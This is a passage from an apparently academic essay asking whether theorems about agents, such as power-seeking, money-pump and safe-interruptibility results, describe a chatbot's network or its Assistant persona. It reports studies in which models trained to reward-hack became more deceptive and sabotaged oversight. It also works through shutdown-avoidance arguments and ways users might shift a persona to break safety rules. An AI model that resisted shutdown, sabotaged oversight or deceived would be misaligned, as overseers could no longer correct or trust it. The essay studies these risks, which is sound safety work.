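Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Nguyen combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied both the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a bias toward the word "heads" could not produce the result. Base models assigned the harmless outcome a probability near 50%, with one mild exception. The table gives the average probability for some of the post-trained models.

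| Post-trained model | Probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% |

The bias was usually larger in larger models. A small Gemma model leaned slightly towards the harmful outcome, and Nguyen could not explain why.

Nguyen also asked the models, in the Assistant's own turn, which task they would rather do. The harmful tasks that the Assistant rejected most strongly tended to shift the coin's odds most. The odds also shifted in versions of the models with emergent misalignment. With two of the three harmful training sets, Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the harmful outcome, giving the harmless one only about 42% or 43%. The larger Qwen models still favoured the harmless outcome, but by less. The harmful training included no user messages that could have taught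 the models to expect malicious users.

The mixture formula treats the user as another character $z$, with behaviour $\pi_w(a \mid h, z)$. The coin-flip results imply that this behaviour depends partly on what the Assistant prefers. Chat software normally stops the network at the end of the Assistant's turn, so users rarely see its predictions of what they will say. But if a model planned a negotiation by predicting the other side's replies, the same bias could skew those predictions towards the replies the Assistant preferred. A proof that assumed the two characters were independent would not account for this bias.

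### How the rival views explain the results

*The persona selection model* gives three explanations of the result without choosing between them. On the operating-system view, where only characters have goals, the result is "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthened the Assistant's traits so much that they spread to other speakers. On the narrative view, the network has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's.

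Harmful training changed both the Assistant's character and the network, and the coin's bias moved with the character. That shift could equally reflect leakage or a change in preferences that belonged to the network. Nguyen concludes that the results do not separate the two readings, and suggests testing models that developers have trained to have quite different characters, to see whether the coin's bias follows the character.

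Another observation makes a strong version of the shoggoth view less plausible. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. If a network had goals of its own, one might expect signs of them outside the chat format too, but most of what these models write there resembles a base model's output. There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of a document on how to make anthrax, also without dialogue formatting.

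### Features that appear only after post-training

Post-training creates some new internal features, which it should not do if it only selected among existing characters. *The persona selection model* cites a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusing requests, responding to false information, answering questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate speakers in a chat.

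Someone who holds the operating-system view can regard these as additions to the Assistant, or as simple filters on what the network writes. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can regard them as the beginnings of something new. The 1% figure doesn't help much, because it is a count of features and not a measure of their influence, and a single refusal feature could determine an entire reply.

Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be biased towards their view. Features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training, so researchers would find more inherited features even if the new ones were important.

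The methods used in the emergent misalignment experiments make this warning more serious. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then applied it to the fine-tuned models. Likewise, the method in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* can identify only which existing features became stronger or weaker. These experiments are good evidence that inherited features influence misalignment but poor evidence that nothing else does, because a new source of goals would probably not have appeared among the features examined.

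*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a test that relies less on finding legible features. If post-training selects a character that the base model had already learned, the base model should help us understand what the finished model does. One case is a chatbot with secret instructions to love owls and to convey this in everything it writes, which then produces only lists of numbers. The test is how much of such behaviour we can work out by consulting the base model. Any behaviour we could not explain this way might be something that post-training added.

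### Reward hacking and permission

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, is a more realistic cause of misalignment than bad advice in a training set. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The models showed no misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive, made more things up, and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active. Learning to cheat thus had wider effects than would be expected from a narrow programming trick, but it did not produce the general malice that bad advice did.

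If these effects come from what cheating implies about the Assistant, developers should be able to prevent them by changing what cheating implies. Two groups of researchers tested this idea in 2025 with a method called inoculation prompting. In the version that *The persona selection model* describes, the model trains on the same insecure code, but the user's message asks for insecure code, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

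An example with invented figures shows why permission might matter. Suppose that one in a thousand of the characters the Assistant might be is malicious. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw half the time without being asked, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 50 = \frac{50}{999}, \qquad \frac{1}{999} \times 50^2 = \frac{2500}{999}.$$

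The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one flawed program and to 71% after two. If the user asks for a flawed program, and malicious and non-malicious programmers would both supply it 90% of the time, the probability does not change.

Real training is not this simple, and Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Inoculation prompting can also be explained without characters. The network may learn to write insecure code when a user asks for it, in which case its behaviour elsewhere would not need to change. To favour the character account, an experiment would have to vary what the behaviour implies about the speaker while keeping the cues for when to produce it equally clear.

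On either explanation, the replies that training reinforces do not determine what the model learns from them. A theorem about the learning process based only on the reward and the rewarded behaviour would give the same prediction with and without permission, and that prediction would be wrong in one of the two cases.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues expect the character account to weaken if post-training teaches new abilities rather than just bringing out ones the base model already had. The evidence they cite is mixed. Language models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, but in another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability they had lacked. Even with much more training, a network might still build on a character, because each generation's pre-training data contains more text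 about earlier chatbots, and so a more detailed picture of what an AI assistant is like.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect post-training to change the relation between network and character. Unlike pre-training, post-training often rewards words for their results, and usually only the Assistant's words count towards the training signal. The network could therefore come to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions.

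In experiments, Llama, Qwen and other post-trained models were more certain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats, a unit of uncertainty, in models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference. When a post-trained Llama played other characters, it was still most certain as the default Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) therefore interprets this kind of self-recognition as recognition of the Assistant.

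This result is evidence against a simulator that treats all its characters alike, but greater certainty about one's own text isn't a goal. The result is compatible with the Assistant being the source of the system's goals, and might even make the Assistant a better description of the whole system. Goals that diverged from the Assistant's would be a problem for the character account, but the experiment did not look for them.

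OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training, lets researchers see when each change occurs.

| Stage of post-training | Model is more certain of its own text | Coin favours the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | Barely |
| After training on example replies | Only in the Assistant's turn | Barely |
| After training on preferences between pairs of replies | In every format tested | Yes |
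| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | More strongly | Yes, with a further increase in one format |

The largest change in the coin-flip test came from training on preferences, before the reinforcement learning began. Nguyen also tested a version of OLMo trained with the same sequence of methods but specialised in reasoning, and the bias did not appear at any stage. The preference data for that version compared strong reasoning with weak reasoning, while the data for the ordinary chat version compared replies to users. This suggests that what developers reward may matter more than how much reinforcement learning they do, although two training runs can't establish that in general.

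Heavier training on long tasks could still change how far the Assistant accounts for a system's goals. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the best available, and did not test agents whose own words alternate with search results and program output. Wang and colleagues note that their tools worked on models before and after brief fine-tuning, and that longer training might require other tools. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the systems for which we most need to know whether the Assistant is the only source of goals.

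## How much a misplaced theorem loses

We don't know whether the Assistant accounts for a chatbot's goals, so a theorem about agents may be applied to the wrong object when it is used to describe a chatbot. How much this matters depends on what the proof uses. Researchers have adapted a theorem about power-seeking from one object to another over several papers, so we can see what each change required. The argument about coherent choice can fail completely when several characters share in making the choices.

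### Power-seeking as a fact about optimal policies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021).

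Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it can go to a library or a garden, and it remains forever wherever it ends up.

```
start ── shut down ─────────── off
   └──── stay on ──── left ─── library
                 └─── right ── garden
```

We can give the three end states rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in six ways.

| Reward for off | Reward for library | Reward for garden | Best first move |
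|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six arrangements. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with the library's or the garden's makes staying on best. With nine places to go instead of two, staying on would be best in nine tenths of the arrangements.

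Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an agent could get from there by acting optimally, across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The junction between the library and the garden has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The general theorem covers environments with finitely many states. Suppose the lasting outcomes an agent can reach through action $a$ include a copy of those it can reach through action $b$. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour $a$ as favour $b$. Shutdown leads to only one lasting outcome, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid it.

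The theorem is therefore about a rule that assigns an optimal policy to each reward function. "Most" refers to reward functions, not to agents that someone might build, and an agent with the rewards in the first row of the table always shuts down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They leave the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

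### Moving the theorem to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent need not be optimal if its decision procedure is retargetable. In the shutdown example, this means that each parameter setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ rearrangements that lead to staying on, and the rearrangements of different settings don't overlap. At least $n$ times as many settings therefore lead to staying on as to shutdown. In our tree, $n$ is 2.

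The theorem's retargetability condition does not require a procedure to have goals. One of the paper's examples of a retargetable procedure is a rule for the video game Pac-Man that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward, so nobody can retarget it towards the other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm can learn to reach a sword a few rooms away. If it produces a policy that stays in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the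 sword makes it produce a policy that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable.

To conclude that a particular trained system will seek power, we need two further assumptions. The first is that changing the reward would redirect the trained policy towards a wide range of outcomes, including some that require power to reach. Turner and Tadepalli think that different rewards would train different internal goals, but they label this speculation. The second is that the reward the developers used is typical of its rearrangements. In a forum discussion, jannes elstner similarly argues that the parameter belongs to the training procedure and not to the agent. The theorem is then about selecting from an ensemble of agents, which is weaker than a claim about any one agent.

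*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from an agent that has finished training. It defines the agent's training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the agents in the coin game, these include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

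Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it must choose whether to shut down, and it cannot reach any state it visited in training. The training record doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach, so we can swap those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. If the agent can reach $n$ states that it can keep revisiting, and is patient enough to value them, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

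Suppose the agent gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step before. It is "patient enough" for a state to count towards $n$ if the total weight of its future visits to that state is more than 1. If the agent can reach the state after 20 steps and then stay there, the total is $0.9^{19}/0.1$, or about 1.35, so the state counts. If the journey takes 30 steps, the total is about 0.47, so the state does not count.

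Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. With $n = 9$, nine tenths of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. But if training is 20 times as likely to produce each goal that favours shutdown as each goal that opposes it, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is $9/(9+20)$, or 31%. Training could easily create such a bias, in either direction, because a network uses the same weights in new situations as in familiar ones.

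### Doubts about counting goals, and replies

Turner's later work weakens the connection between reward functions and trained agents. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely, as if reward functions described trained agents' goals reasonably well, and they cite Turner's essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had also corrected an earlier post, conceding that one relationship he had shown was "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable.

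In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem does not support the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

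Another objection is that the theorem depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If we replace "off" in our tree with eight such states, there are ten lasting outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in eight tenths of the arrangements. If real agents would go there, developers could easily make them harmless. If real agents would instead regard the eight states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the original argument.

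Thorstad's objection to rearranging values applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice of goal. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

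He also argues that language models understand morality well enough to make extreme misalignment less likely. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it said it would not infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This is weaker evidence than his formal objections because it shows what the Assistant character says about an imagined case, and we need a further assumption to infer what the network would do.

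One reply is to argue about trained policies without counting reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with far-reaching misaligned goals would be deceptively aligned during training, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. This argument is correctly about the trained policy, but it assumes that such goals arise and that the policy plans to achieve them.

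*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. It concedes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis does not predict what the agent will do. The thesis should be more predictive when agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. One possible reason is that near-total control, if the agent can get it without giving up or risking much, comes close to keeping open every outcome that the alternative does, and more. An option that does this is at least as good for every goal, and we don't need to rearrange any rewards to show it. In a choice between more money and more friends, neither option keeps open everything the other does.

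The theorem still holds for optimal policies after these objections and replies, but they don't establish how often trained networks avoid shutdown. Researchers would have to study trained networks to find that out.

### Sure loss and the single chooser

Arguments about coherent choice also often begin with an idealised agent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader gives it B in return for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny. The agent then has C again but three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

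Decision theorists call this argument the money pump and use it to defend transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They disagree about whether it works against agents that foresee the whole sequence of trades and might refuse the first one. Some writers on AI also conclude that capable agents will avoid such losses and so come to behave as if they were maximising a utility function.

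The argument assumes that one chooser makes all the trades, keeps the same preferences, and cares about losing money. Suppose a language model can write as three characters, X, Y and Z, each with a weight of one third.

| | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A > B > C | A | B | A |
| Y | B > C > A | B | B | C |
| Z | C > A > B | A | C | C |
| The system | None | A, two times in three | B, two times in three | C, two times in three |

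Every character is coherent, but the system's usual choices form a cycle. The same pattern can occur when three people vote, which is called Condorcet's paradox.

If the model draws a new character for each offer, a trader can always offer something the system usually prefers to what it holds. The system accepts two thirds of the time, so it pays about 600 pennies over 900 offers. If one character handled all the offers, the trader would get two pennies at most. Starting with C, X would buy B and then A, Y would buy only B, and Z would buy nothing.

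The system is not maximising the characters' average utility either. If each character values its favourite at 2, its next choice at 1 and its last at 0, all three items have an average value of 1. An agent that maximised the average would have no reason to pay for any exchange.

A dominant character reduces the loss, but less than we might expect. Suppose X has a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The system now usually prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, which is coherent. But when it holds A, it still accepts C one time in ten, and then it soon pays to return through B to A. Three sales take about 12 offers on average, so 900 offers cost it about 223 pennies. A researcher who recorded only its usual choices would miss this loss.

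### What tests of coherence measure

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the coherence of language models' choices. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a model in which the value of each outcome varies around a mean. If outcome $x$ has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, then

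$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is above one half exactly when $\mu_x$ is greater than $\mu_y$, so no choice of means can reproduce the three characters' cycle.

Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a utility function described their choices better. The chance that preferences over three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The system with three equal characters would produce a cycle in a third of trials on A, B and C, since $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$.

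This is good evidence that a large model does not usually switch between sharply conflicting rankings when it answers this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. But their result does not show whether the ranking belongs to the network or to the Assistant, because the character account also predicts coherent answers if the Assistant gives nearly all of them.

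Tests with different personas favour the more limited interpretation. Besides testing the evil persona, Gilg and colleagues added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, and the model's choices between tasks shifted to match. A user who can edit the conversation can therefore change the model's preferences between trades. Even if each set of preferences were coherent, that coherence would not protect the system from a sure loss to that user.

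Small changes in a prompt can have unpredictable effects, so *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) repeated some of its tests with different words for good and bad. It also gave models true and false information about their own identity. False identities are a useful test here because they change which character the model identifies as without changing its weights.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. In seven models, the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of choices that had not been used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other prompts changed something else. A panel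 of language models compared pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The difference in writing quality between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes was consistent with chance. The models could write better when urged to, so the test could have detected an effect. A coherent agent might still behave this way if it doubted that the sponsor existed, or if training had taught it to do its best whatever the reward. But the experiment shows that we can't infer a utility function that governs everything a model does from coherent answers alone. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so some consequences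 mentioned in a prompt can affect the work.

### Three grades of damage

A theorem that covers every policy can be applied to a frozen network without loss, because a frozen network is a policy. We still have to check the theorem's other conditions, such as how well the network performs. If applying a theorem to a new object requires an extra premise, the argument can be repaired if that premise can be tested. If the new object lacks something the proof uses, such as an update rule or a single ranking, the theorem supports no conclusion about it.

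| Theorem | Stated object | Claimed object | Missing premise | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at long goals requires a world model | Any fixed policy that succeeds | Frozen network | None about the object | None |
| A prompt can bring out a rare, ill-behaved component | Any model that contains such a component | Frozen language model | None about the object | None |
| Online-to-batch conversion | Learner, through a random past hypothesis | Final network | Later examples resemble training, and the last network is no worse than a typical one | Repairable |
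| Agents that adapt well encode a causal model | Policy oracle | Frozen network told what has changed | It responds well to enough changes | Repairable |
| No training strategy guarantees honesty | Training strategy | One trained network, said to be dishonest | Training produced the dishonest agent and not an honest one | Repairable |
| Bound on a Bayesian predictor's loss | Bayesian learner | Frozen network that learns in context | It predicts nearly optimally, and training included the task | Repairable |
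| Most reward functions favour staying on | Optimal policies across reward functions | One trained agent | It learned a goal, and training did not favour goals that accept shutdown | Repairable, but not yet repaired |
| Cyclic preferences lead to sure loss | Single chooser | One character in a chatbot | That character makes all the linked choices | Repairable |
| Cyclic preferences lead to sure loss | Single chooser | System that keeps changing characters | One ranking behind all the choices | Total |
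| Safe interruptibility | Learning algorithm in the long run | Frozen network that does not learn in context | An update rule | Total |
| Low regret in matching pennies | Player who keeps adjusting | One frozen strategy | The ability to respond to the opponent | Total |
| Convergence to the highest reward | Learner that keeps trying every action | Chatbot said to want reward | Exhaustive exploration, and reward as its goal | Total |

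Each grade applies to a particular move of a theorem rather than to the theorem itself, which is why sure loss appears twice. The grade can also change if the system changes. For example, a frozen network that runs a learning algorithm in context has something like an update rule, so safe interruptibility becomes a repairable case.

A repair is useful only if we can establish the missing premise without establishing the conclusion first. If researchers could show that a chatbot pursues reward as its goal, they would no longer need the convergence theorem to argue that it wants reward. But they could measure how often a persona changes during a series of trades without knowing how much money the system will lose. They could then use the theorem, or a calculation like the one with 900 offers, to draw a conclusion about the loss from that measurement.

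### Whether other idealizations cost more

A defender of these theorems might reply that applying them to the wrong object is a minor problem. Proofs often assume unlimited computation, or a learner whose prior (the possibilities it considers at the start, with their probabilities) includes the truth. No real system has unlimited computation, and few clearly have such a prior, so perhaps we should worry about these assumptions before asking whose policy the theorem describes.

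A small example supports this reply. A Bayesian predictor gives equal prior probability to two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. If the real coin is one of these, the predictor's total expected loss is at most $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats) more than that of someone who knows the coin, however many tosses it sees. If the real coin is fair, which the prior rules out, the predictor loses 0.22 nats more per toss in the long run than someone who knows the coin is fair.

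Now suppose the real coin is one of the two, but we apply the bound to a frozen predictor with no memory. Its best strategy is to give heads a probability of one half every time, which loses an extra 0.19 nats per toss. The false prior therefore loses slightly more per toss than the misplacement, but in both cases the total loss grows without limit instead of staying bounded.

The remedies are different, though. If we add a fair coin to the prior and make the three coins equally likely, the total extra loss is again limited, to at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. No change to the prior helps the predictor that has no memory, because it cannot use past flips. Similarly, more computation can bring a planner closer to the optimal policy, but it doesn't give a frozen network an update rule or give three characters the same ranking.

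We also can't judge a theorem's other idealizations until we know which object it describes. For a network that learns in context, the prior comes from its training tasks. For the developers' training algorithm, the prior is the tendency to find some networks before others. For a character, it is what the character believes, which may be false because the story requires it. One of these priors could include the truth while the others exclude it. Assumptions about exploration also depend on the object, since a training process may try a dangerous action thousands of times in simulation while the released agent can try it only once.

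The reply is right that a correctly placed theorem can still be useless, but we need to specify the object it describes. Without knowing the object, we can't work out how much the theorem's other idealizations limit its usefulness.

### What a safety argument would have to show

Suppose a developer argues that outsiders will not talk its agent out of a safety rule, because the agent's preferences are coherent and rank following the rule above anything an outsider could offer. The developer would first have to say whether these preferences belong to the network or to the Assistant. If they belong to the Assistant, the developer needs evidence about how often something other than the Assistant chooses the agent's actions, including in long tasks and when users try to change its persona. An average would not be enough, as the example of the system with a weight of 0.9 on X showed, because outsiders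 who can try again need only an occasional lapse.

The developer would also have to show that the preferences it measured guide the agent's actions. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results, answers to hypothetical questions are not enough. Better evidence would come from tasks in which the agent could gain by breaking the rule, with the stakes, wording and persona varied separately. The developer should also estimate how much the conclusion weakens when a premise is only approximately true. For example, if another character has a 1% chance of making each decision, it is almost certain to make at least one of 1,000 independent decisions.

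The safe interruptibility theorem is about the learning process, so a developer who cites it in a safety argument would have to show that the training run came close to meeting the theorem's conditions and that the released network kept the resulting behaviour in new situations.

Critics of power-seeking arguments have a similar burden if they want to conclude that a system is safe. Thorstad's objections weaken a proof that agents will avoid shutdown, but they don't show that a particular agent will accept it. A developer would still have to test the agent in situations where staying on would help it finish its task.
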